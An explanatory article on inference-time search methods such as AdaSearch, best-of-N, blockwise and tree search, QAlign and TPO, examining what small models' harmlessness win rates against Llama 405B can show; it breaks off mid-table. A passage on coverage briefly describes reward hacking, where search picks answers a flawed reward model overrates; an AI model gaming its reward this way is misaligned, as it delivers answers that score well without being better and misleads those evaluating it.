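# Small language models with inference-time search against larger aligned models: what a win rate against one baseline can and cannot show

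## What is being compared?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Inference-time search is a way to get better answers from such a model without changing it. The model writes several candidates for a whole answer or for part of one. A second model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) applied a search method called AdaSearch to eight models of about 7 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 405B, which has 405 billion. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picked the more harmless answer in each pair. With search, all eight small models won on more than 70% of the prompts. Whether this win rate shows that the small models had become better aligned than the large one depends a good deal on what went into the comparison.

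### Base models and aligned models

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. More parameters generally let a model store more knowledge and handle harder tasks, but require more memory and computation. The model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process, called sampling, gives different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and search depends on that variety. In the AdaSearch experiments, the software drew from at most the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the candidate answers differed without becoming nonsense.

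Language models are trained in stages, and a base model has only learned to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

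That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Here, an aligned model is one that has had preference tuning to make it helpful and harmless.

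This training can matter more than size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By 2025, then, it was not new for a small model to beat one over 100 times its size if the larger one lacked the same training, so it matters whether the model AdaSearch was compared with had been tuned. Quamar and colleagues call it only "LLAMA-405B" and do not specify a base or a tuned version. Their own DPO-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters beat it on 70.90% of prompts without search.

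### What a reward model learns

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its training data consist of pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one somebody preferred. As Lambert sets out, the usual method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

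The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two responses' reward scores into the probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Adding ten points to every score would change none of the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The top candidate out of thirty has the highest score of the group, but all thirty may be bad.

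For harmlessness, AdaSearch uses OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) as its selector. This reward model has 0.3 billion parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the models it steers. Its repository page lists HH-RLHF among its training datasets, and the prompts for the comparison with Llama 405B also came from HH-RLHF.

### What "helpful" and "harmless" mean in the data

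HH-RLHF is a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers created it by chatting with language models and choosing between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness part, workers asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behavior, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counts as the harmless one.

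Bai and colleagues deliberately did not define "helpful" or "harmless" for the crowdworkers. They let them follow their own intuitions, hoping that variety and numbers would make up for the lack of rules. The core of the dataset has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 more for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. When the researchers checked a sample of the labels, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

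Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and a thorough answer to a burglar's question helps him commit a crime. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their term for a reward model) trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance when tested on the other.

The dataset labels a conversation "harmless" when it is the less harmful of two, so it may still be harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 4,200 conversations with this label. In 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it repeated the question, misunderstood it or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but were chosen because the alternative was worse. The workers' provocations also vary in seriousness. Some concern violent crime, while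 one asks what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. All these comparisons carry the same weight, so a reward model trained on them learns, among other things, to score garbled replies above toxic ones.

Quamar and colleagues also tested their method on HarmfulQA, which *IterAlign* (2024) describes as 1,960 harmful questions spread over ten topics. Two papers that both report results on "HH-RLHF" may not have used the same prompts, because the name can refer to different data. *IterAlign* uses "hh-rlhf" for a set of 38,961 transcripts of people attacking AI assistants, with ratings of how harmful each transcript is.

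### A team against a single answer

On their own, five of the eight small models lost to Llama 405B more often than they won. With AdaSearch, Llama 405B was compared with a system that combined the small model, the search procedure and the selector, and this system won more often than it lost in all eight cases. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that some search methods use the selector to score several complete answers and keep the best, while others use it to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. AdaSearch falls between these, building an answer from four blocks of 32 tokens and choosing among candidates for each block.

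The small system generates 3,840 tokens to deliver an answer of at most 128. Quamar and colleagues describe no search for Llama 405B, so it apparently answered once, using a thirtieth of the tokens. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a more symmetrical measure, the "inference-time win rate", for which both models use the same search procedure before their answers are compared. Quamar and colleagues do not report this figure for Llama 405B.

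Someone paying for the hardware may not care whether the comparison is symmetrical. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory and one with 405 billion about 810. The saving in computation is smaller. If the work per token grows in proportion to the parameter count, generating thirty times the tokens with a model one fifty-eighth the size takes roughly half the work of a single Llama 405B answer, before counting the selector. Size can also make a product fail. Lambert attributes the failure of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with consumers to a base model too large to serve to millions of users.

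Retraining is the other expense. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) presents steering a frozen model as a way to avoid the cost of RLHF or DPO. Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that open research groups could not afford. Search also makes it easy to change the objective. An operator can swap the selector, or blend the scores of two reward models, and the next answer will reflect the change. A model with trained-in preferences would have to be trained again to make the same change.

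### One evaluation, start to finish

Quamar and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a three-paragraph pep talk, meant for a teenager who feels worthless and wants to leave school. The small model begins by drafting six possible openings, and the selector scores each one. (The blocks in this illustration are 16 tokens long, half the length used in the experiments.)

| Candidate opening | Selector's score |
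|---|---|
| "I'm proud you spoke up" | 0.92 |
| "Courage shows already" | 0.85 |
| "School feels useless now" | 0.70 |
| A remark about migrating blue whales, as a lesson in persistence | 0.60 |
| "Stop whining and work harder" | 0.35 |
| Advice to quit, since people like the reader rarely succeed | 0.05 |

The search keeps the top candidate and discards the other five. The small model then drafts three continuations of that opening, and the search keeps one. The model drafts two continuations of the result, the search again keeps one, and the model writes a single closing block. The finished answer praises the teenager for speaking up, describes each day of learning as a brick in a stronger future self, and suggests celebrating small victories.

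The comparison response is an ordinary sample from the vanilla model, which is the same small model without search. It happens to start with the line about school feeling useless, then recommends finishing today's assignment and listing three recent achievements.

GPT-4.1 receives the request and both answers, in shuffled order, with instructions to compare them only on how harmless and non-toxic they are and to always name a winner. It picked the answer from the search, calling it warmer and its supportive tone "safer and more effective", though it also described the other answer as generally constructive. Neither answer would hurt anyone, but the instructions gave GPT-4.1 no way to record that. As printed, both answers are also shorter than three paragraphs, which a verdict on harmlessness alone does not reflect.

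In the comparison with Llama 405B, that model's answer replaces the vanilla answer as the baseline for every system. The evaluators calculate the win rate by dividing wins by wins plus losses, using 300 prompts in the main experiments. They do this three times, with a new shuffle each time, and average the results. Mistral-7B, one of the eight small models, had a win rate of 73.77% with search and 43.82% without it.

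### Four claims resting on one number

A reader could take a figure like 73.77% as support for at least four different claims:

1. GPT-4.1, given these instructions, preferred the small system's answers on most of these prompts.
2. People would prefer them too.
3. The small system is safer, or more helpful, when people actually use it.
4. Search can replace a larger model, or replace alignment training.

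The win rate measures the claim about GPT-4.1 more or less directly. The others all need something extra.

To infer people's preferences from GPT-4.1's choices, one has to know that those choices match human ones, and which humans they match. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on more than a third of the comparisons they both labeled. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their training aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

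Even a solid human preference can be a poor guide to behavior in use. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers warned against reading much into this, because the result did not necessarily reflect performance on real-world tasks and nobody in the test was trying to trick the model. Real users ask follow-up questions, and some try to trick the model. Most also want help, but the AdaSearch judge was instructed to ignore helpfulness.

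The claim about replacement is the most ambitious, and Quamar and colleagues come close to making it. They conclude that search lets smaller models "achieve the alignment quality of models over 50 times their size". But a harmlessness contest tests very little of what the extra parameters are for, such as knowledge or difficult reasoning. The small system also still depends on alignment training, because its selector learned from comparisons that had to be collected from people. Training a much smaller model to choose, instead of training the model that writes, is cheaper and may be a good trade. Ordinary fine-tuning was not redundant either. With search, the two small models that had already been fine-tuned won 84.26% and 84.77% of their contests with Llama 405B, while none of the other six won more than 75.89%.

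## How does inference-time search improve a small model's answers?

Inference-time search makes a small model's better runs reach the user more often. The model learns nothing from the search and could have written the same answer on an ordinary run. The improvement therefore depends on how good the better runs are and whether the selector can identify them.

### Best-of-N

In the simplest method, best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers to a prompt, the selector scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Quamar and colleagues mainly compare AdaSearch with best-of-30. Thirty answers of 128 tokens come to 3,840 tokens, the same number AdaSearch generates.

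How often should best-of-N beat a single ordinary answer from the same model? Suppose the judge ranks answers exactly as the selector does, and no two answers tie. The contest then involves N + 1 answers, all drawn from the same model in the same way, so each is equally likely to be the best of the lot. N of them belong to the search and one to the vanilla model. The search therefore wins with probability

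$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

If a selector and a judge rank answers the same way, the selector's choice from N answers beats one more answer from the same model with probability N/(N + 1). This is 50% for N = 1, 80% for N = 4 and 96.8% for N = 30. Going from 30 candidates to 99 adds only about two points. The calculation holds even if the ranking doesn't reflect quality. A selector that chose the answer with the most commas would also win 96.8% of the time with 30 candidates, if the judge ranked answers by commas too.

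Ties lower the win rate of a model with search against the same model without it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that choosing the best of N candidates gives a win rate of at most N/(N+1), and gave a simple example where it stays well below that. The model in the example has only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with a probability of one half. With many candidates, the search nearly always returns the good output, but the model without search also produces it half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate never exceeds 75%. Ties are also common on real prompts like "What is the capital of France?", because almost every draw gives the same answer.

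The assumption that the selector and judge agree introduces a larger error. In the AdaSearch experiments, GPT-4.1 preferred the best of 30 answers to the vanilla model's answer on 62% to 77% of HH-RLHF prompts, depending on the model, well below 96.8%.

Picking high scorers also changes how the system behaves overall. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the search might return, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the search is to give it than the vanilla model, then average over the answers the search does return. A value of zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-N,

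$$\text{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

All possible answers can be placed on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of N draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$ at position $u$. The formula is the average natural logarithm of that density, which is 2.43 for N = 30.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula for best-of-N's divergence from the original model, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. A low divergence suggests that the model's other abilities have survived the selection. Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was in the original model.

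### Coverage

When the small model is compared with a different model, the N + 1 answers no longer come from the same source, so the win rate also depends on how often a single draw wins. Suppose Llama 405B's answer to a prompt scores higher than 90% of the small model's answers. A single draw from the small model then wins 10% of the time. The chance that all thirty draws lose is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so best-of-30 wins about 96% of the time. In general, if a single draw wins with probability $p$, the best of N wins with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, again assuming that the selector and the judge agree.

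| Where the opponent's answer falls among the small model's scores | One draw wins | Best of 30 wins | Best of 300 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 10% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| Above anything the model writes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the problem of coverage. Search can turn a rare success into a common one, but it can't select what the model never writes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a formal definition that compares the sampled model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a better one, $\pi^*$:

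$$\text{Cov}_M = P_{y \sim \pi^*}\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \ge M\right)$$

This is the share of the better model's answers that it is at least M times more likely to give than the sampled model is. A low value means good coverage. Sriraman and Block prove that in some cases any method limited to sampling and scoring needs roughly M samples to match the better model, even with a perfect reward model. With an imperfect reward model, more samples also bring more chances to pick an answer that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking, so raising N beyond its best value makes the results worse.

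Coverage is probably easy to achieve for harmlessness. On many provocative prompts, the small model only has to produce one decent refusal in thirty attempts, which is much more likely to happen by chance than producing a difficult proof.

An average win rate is a poor guide to coverage on individual prompts. The vanilla Mistral-7B beat Llama 405B on about 44% of prompts. If it had a 44% chance of winning on every prompt, an ideal selector with thirty candidates would win on practically every prompt. If it instead always won on 44% of the prompts and never on the rest, search would leave the win rate at 44%. The actual result must lie between these extremes, and finding out where requires repeated samples on each prompt.

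### Choosing block by block

Best-of-N gives each answer a single score, so it discards an excellent opening when the ending is terrible.

Selecting an answer part by part can work much better than selecting among complete answers. In a simplified example, an answer has four parts, each part has an independent 20% chance of being good, and the selector always recognizes a good part. Only 0.16% of complete answers have four good parts, so best-of-30 finds one about 5% of the time. If the model instead writes thirty versions of each part in turn, keeping a good one before moving on, it generates the same amount of text but gets four good parts 99.5% of the time. Real text doesn't divide this neatly, but selecting part by part still has an advantage.

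Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proposed this as blockwise best-of-K, where K is the number of candidates. They reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-K with as little as a tenth of the candidates. Users also wait less, because a system can display the first block as soon as it has chosen one, while ordinary best-of-K has to finish every candidate answer before it can show anything. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test on 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In that test, choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward across several objectives than choosing the best of sixteen complete answers.

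Blockwise search moves a model's output further from the base model's than best-of-K does for the same number of tokens. Mudgal and colleagues bound this divergence by adding up the best-of-K bound for every block. With thirty candidates in each of four blocks, the bound is 9.7, compared with 2.4 for best-of-30. The actual divergences may be well below these bounds. Mudgal and colleagues kept the divergence in their experiments under 10 because the model showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that.

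### The AdaSearch schedule

AdaSearch is blockwise best-of-N with an uneven number of candidates, as in the pep-talk example. For an answer of 128 tokens, its main schedule is [64, 32, 16, 8]. The model writes 64 versions of the first 32 tokens, then 32 continuations of the highest-scoring one, then 16 for the next block and 8 for the last. Each time, the selector scores the whole text so far together with the prompt.

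The schedule totals 120 blocks, or 3,840 generated tokens. The uniform schedule, [30, 30, 30, 30], also totals 120 blocks, so any difference between the two comes from how the candidates are distributed.

Quamar and colleagues use more candidates at the start because they think the opening largely determines the rest of the answer. One of their examples is a question about the best way to hack someone's computer. The vanilla answer begins by recommending a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, and then explains how it works. The better answer begins by advising against hacking, then suggests contacting the owner about security.

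On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, they also calculated how much the selector's scores varied among the candidates for each block. The variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth. When the candidates for the last block all score about the same, it hardly matters which one is selected, so extra candidates there are mostly wasted.

It is less clear whether that justifies such a steep schedule. A 75% fall in variance only halves the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 candidates beats the average by about 2.34 standard deviations, the best of 30 by 2.04 and the best of 8 by 1.42. Moving from the uniform schedule to AdaSearch's thus gains 0.30 of a standard deviation in the first block and loses 0.62 in the last, where the standard deviation is half as large. These two changes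 roughly cancel, and the third block also loses something. By this rough estimate, the falling variance justifies giving the opening only somewhat more candidates. Justifying the steeper schedule requires the other argument, that a good opening improves everything after it.

Decaying schedules had a modest advantage in the experiments. Quamar and colleagues tried three: the one above, a linear one ([42, 34, 26, 18]) and a quadratic one ([60, 36, 16, 8]). Against the vanilla model on HH-RLHF, their average win rate ranged from 0.3 points below the uniform schedule's to 4.8 points above it, depending on the model. In a separate test of decay rates, multiplying the number of candidates by 0.4 to 0.6 at each block worked best. Steeper schedules left too few candidates for the later blocks, and flatter ones left too few at the start.

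### Scoring text that isn't finished

Unlike best-of-N, blockwise search requires the selector to evaluate an answer from its first 32 tokens, which is a problem because people usually choose between answers after reading both to the end.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models score unfinished answers in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, cut them short, and checked whether the beginning of the preferred answer got the higher score. It did in 57% of pairs after five tokens and 60% after fifty, when guessing would give 50%. Part of the difficulty is that a good answer and a bad one can start in much the same way. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human readers, picked the beginning of the preferred answer less than 45% of the time at five tokens and less than 65% at fifty.

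Smaller reward models also seem to need more text to tell answers apart. Xie and colleagues measured the gap between the two answers' scores, which widens as the answers get longer. A reward model with 13 billion parameters reached 63% of its largest gap after 15 tokens. A DeBERTa reward model, which has the same architecture as AdaSearch's selector, needed 35 tokens, slightly more than the 32 after which AdaSearch makes its first choice.

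Quamar and colleagues checked their selector by correlating its scores for partial answers with its scores for the finished ones. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the partial scores put about 71% of pairs in their final order after the first block and 92% after the third. They take this as evidence that partial scores predict final ones well. But the search makes its biggest choice, one opening out of 64, when the scores are least reliable, and it can't reverse that choice later. The high correlation after the third block is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three quarters of the answer is already written by then.

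One remedy is to train on partial text. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate "prefix scorer" to predict the average reward an unfinished answer will get if the model continues it. Xie and colleagues retrain the reward model on pairs of answers cut at random points. They drop pairs where a second reward model scores the beginning of the worse answer higher, and give more weight to pairs where that model's confidence is high. This raised scores in GPT-4 evaluations by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summarization and reasoning. AdaSearch avoids such training by using an existing reward model as it is.

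### Beam search and tree search

Beam search is another way to cope with unreliable early scores, because it keeps several partial answers instead of committing to one. With a width of three, the model might write three continuations for each of three openings, and the selector would score all nine and keep the best three. An opening that scored second-best at first can still lead to the final answer. The amount of computation rises quickly, because the model must write a separate set of continuations for every opening it keeps. Quamar and colleagues' version, AdaBeam, shrinks the width from block to block.

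Beam search still can't recover an opening once it has dropped it. Monte Carlo tree search can. Programmers originally developed it for games, where a program has to decide which lines of play deserve a closer look. In *W2S-AlignTree*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it to text. The prompt is the root of a tree, each branch adds a chunk of text, and every path from the root is a partial answer. The search repeats four steps:

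1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, follow the most promising branch at each fork until reaching a point with no branches yet.
2. **Expansion.** Let the language model write several new chunks from there.
3. **Evaluation.** Score each resulting partial answer.
4. **Backpropagation.** Pass the scores back up the tree, so that each fork carries the highest score found anywhere beyond it.

The rule for "most promising" has two parts:

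$$R(s) + c \cdot P(s) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N(s)} \cdot (1 + w H(s))$$

$R(s)$ is the best score found so far along branch $s$. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring. The bonus is larger if the language model gives the branch a high probability $P(s)$, if the search has rarely visited it (a low count $N(s)$), and if the model is uncertain about what comes next, measured by the entropy $H(s)$. The constants $c$ and $w$ set how much the search explores. Without the bonus, the search would keep returning to the first decent answer it found.

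Ding and colleagues pass back the highest score found beyond a fork, because a text generator has no opponent and needs only one good answer. Game-playing programs usually average these scores, because the opponent also gets to choose. When Ding and colleagues tried averages, Llama 3 8B's summarization score dropped from 2.18 to 1.46. After the search, they compare the most promising finished answers by their scores as complete texts and return the best.

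This method scores text by how much likelier a tuned small model is to produce it than the untuned version of the same model, instead of using an ordinary reward model. In some experiments, the two small models had 124 million parameters each and guided models with up to 8 billion. The small models only guide the larger one, which writes the text, so the roles are the reverse of those in AdaSearch's contest. On instruction following, Ding and colleagues tested eight models and scored the results with two separate reward models, for sixteen comparisons. Tree search came first in twelve, and a form of beam search won the other four.

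*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tree search works best when there is a reliable way to check the final answer, such as unit tests for code or numerical checks for mathematics. There is no such test for harmlessness, so even a more thorough search still depends on how the selector rates the answers.

### Sampling instead of picking the winner

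All these methods chase high scores. In principle, the goal is more moderate. Quamar and colleagues begin from a target distribution that also underlies RLHF:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ without any search, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward score. The target multiplies $\pi(y \mid x)$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the model is ten times more likely to write answer A than answer B, but B scores two points higher. The higher score multiplies B's weight relative to A's by about 7.4, so A is still slightly more likely. A large $\beta$ keeps the system close to the original model, while a $\beta$ near zero makes the choice of answer depend almost entirely on the reward.

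Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible because it would require adding up the weights of every possible text. AdaSearch instead takes the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero and keeps the highest-scoring of a fixed number of candidates.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approximate the target more faithfully with a method called QAlign. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that reach a complicated distribution through many small random steps. The model first writes an ordinary answer. QAlign then picks a random position in it, throws away everything after that position, and has the model write a new ending. The new version replaces the old one with probability

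$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{\beta}\right) \cdot \frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}\right\}$$

If both versions are equally long, QAlign always accepts a new version that scores higher. With $\beta$ = 1, it accepts one that scores one point lower 37% of the time, which keeps the process from getting stuck. After many rounds, the versions it has passed through behave like samples from the target. In mathematics, QAlign returns the most common final answer rather than the one with the highest reward. For open-ended text, it returns the version that overlaps most with the others.

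As the search budget grows, QAlign gets closer to a fixed target, while best-of-N favors answers with ever higher reward scores, as if $\beta$ kept falling. If the reward model has flaws, best-of-N will eventually select answers that score well because of them. Faria and Smith applied QAlign to Tülu 3 8B SFT, one of the eight small models in the AdaSearch experiments, and raised its average accuracy by 57% relative to a single answer. They tested it on mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, so the result doesn't show how it would perform on harmlessness.

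### When the candidates are all alike

All of these methods need candidates that differ, and alignment training tends to make a model's answers more similar. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, drew repeated answers to 120 open-ended prompts, grouped them by meaning, and measured the share that fell into the largest group. The median share was 38% for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 97% for the instruction-tuned version. A tuned model with 7 billion parameters reached 100%, although on only 20 prompts. The tuned 3-billion-parameter model opened all 64 of its answers to "Should I buy a horse?" with the same framing and varied only the list of things to consider.

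The answers varied so little that search had few real alternatives to choose from. Ahmed and Elafifi chose among up to 64 answers by taking a typical member of the largest group. This raised the accuracy of three small models by 10 to 29 percentage points on a set of 50 mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts, it raised scores by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale.

Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled, didn't help. It made the answers more varied but worse. Single answers scored 0.81 points lower, and choosing among them recovered only 0.17 points.

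These numbers don't transfer directly to AdaSearch. Two answers with the same overall meaning can differ in tone or in one careless sentence, and a reward model can score them differently while a vote treats them as the same. The measure also counts answers as alike if they share a template but differ in content. The base model's answers were more varied, but it was also less capable, so tuning may not be the only reason for the gap.

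The AdaSearch results offer slight evidence of the same effect. Of the eight small models, the DPO-tuned Llama gained the least from best-of-30, which beat the model's ordinary answer on 62% of prompts. A loss of variety may explain the small gain, or the ordinary answers may already have been good enough to leave little room for improvement.

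## Which small models have been reported to beat larger aligned ones?

The size gap in AdaSearch's result against Llama 405B is unusually wide. Other researchers have reported small models beating aligned models that were larger by a narrower margin, or a model without preference tuning beating an aligned model of the same size. The most extreme claim is for a model with 1 billion parameters in mathematics, where answers can be checked.

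### AdaSearch against Llama 405B

The eight small models come from five families, and two of them are Tülu 3 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with DPO as well. Each model answered the 300 HH-RLHF prompts in three ways, using one ordinary sample, best-of-30, and AdaSearch. GPT-4.1 then compared each answer with Llama 405B's on harmlessness alone. Quamar and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the judge, to keep its verdicts consistent, and to 0.9 for the small models.

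These are the win rates against Llama 405B, in percent, starting with the model that did best with AdaSearch:

| Small model | AdaSearch | Best-of-30 | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B DPO (Tülu 3) | 84.77 | 67.00 | 70.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT (Tülu 3) | 84.26 | 57.05 | 64.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.89 | 46.15 | 49.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.77 | 41.95 | 43.82 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73.22 | 60.54 | 51.33 |
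| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.11 | 42.67 | 42.00 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 70.88 | 62.00 | 41.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.55 | 50.67 | 39.00 |

Without search, the eight models averaged 50.3%, so as a group they were already level with Llama 405B. The six without Tülu's extra training averaged 44.4%.

Best-of-30 raised the overall average win rate to only 53.5% and lowered the win rates of four models, including both Tülu versions. AdaSearch, which generates the same number of tokens and uses the same selector, averaged 75.6%.

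This is hard to reconcile with the same methods' results against each model's own ordinary answers. GPT-4.1 preferred Mistral-7B's best-of-30 answers to its ordinary ones on 76.67% of prompts, and its AdaSearch answers on 80.11%. By that test the two methods are nearly equal, and both are much better than no search. Against Llama 405B, the best-of-30 answers did slightly worse than the ordinary ones and 32 points worse than AdaSearch's. Quamar and colleagues credit the decaying schedule, but its advantage should also have appeared in the comparison with Mistral-7B's ordinary answers. They give no result for the uniform schedule against Llama 405B, which would have separated the effect of the decay from that of choosing block by block.

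Quamar and colleagues don't state which release of Llama 405B they used as the opponent, how they prompted it, what sampling settings they gave it, or whether they cut its answers off at 128 tokens. None of the sample answers they print comes from it. They describe "LLAMA-3.1-8B" as a base model and add "SFT" or "DPO" to the names of the tuned versions. By that convention, "LLAMA-405B" would also be a base model, and the small models would have beaten a larger model that had not been aligned. The name could equally be shorthand for the Instruct version, which Meta tuned to follow instructions.

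Whichever version of Llama 3 the larger model was, Meta released it in 2024, so it was about a year old when the AdaSearch paper appeared in October 2025 and more than two years old by the end of 2026. Some of the small models are older, such as Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

The paper also compares AdaSearch with models that had certainly been preference-tuned, though they were no larger. Quamar and colleagues took two fine-tuned models, trained a copy of each with DPO, and ran AdaSearch on the originals. On HH-RLHF, the Llama model had a win rate of 72.33% with DPO and 78.67% with AdaSearch. For the Mistral model, the figures were 80.00% and 81.33%. The DPO training covered only a quarter of one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

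### Rewriting answers with TPO

AdaSearch can only choose among the texts that the model happens to write. Test-time preference optimization (TPO) also asks the model to improve on its best attempt. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe the procedure:

1. The model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model reads the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers and writes a critique explaining why one is better.
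3. It turns the critique into suggestions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the suggestions, and the reward model scores these too.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, using the best and worst answers so far. After two rounds, the user gets the highest-scoring of the fifteen answers.

One example is the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The best first attempt lists five methods, including wells and fog nets. The worst is to dig a hole or collect dew. The critique praises the longer answer for its detail, and the suggestions are to add real examples, limitations, practical tips and references. The rewritten answer adds Bedouin wells, Saudi desalination plants, fog harvesting in the Atacama and some advice about water-efficient appliances, but no references.

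The main test applied TPO to a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, and compared it mainly with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's own aligned model. Because the two models are the same size, this tests whether search can replace preference tuning, but not whether it can make up for having fewer parameters. Li and colleagues also applied TPO to Mistral-Small, an already aligned model with 22 billion parameters.

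| System | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | HH-RLHF reward | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | −4.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| 70B SFT + TPO, Tülu selector | 33.2 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 0.1 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| 70B SFT + TPO, FsfairX selector | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | −0.6 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| 70B Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | −0.5 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
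| 70B Instruct + TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 1.3 | 89.6 | 71.6 |
| 22B Mistral-Small | 45.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | −0.4 | 87.1 | 57.6 |
| 22B Mistral-Small + TPO | 53.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 1.1 | 90.7 | 62.2 |

Several different scorers produced these numbers:

- **AlpacaEval 2** is a set of 805 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also judges the contests. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.
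- **Arena-Hard** has 500 prompts, an early GPT-4 as the baseline and another automatic judge.
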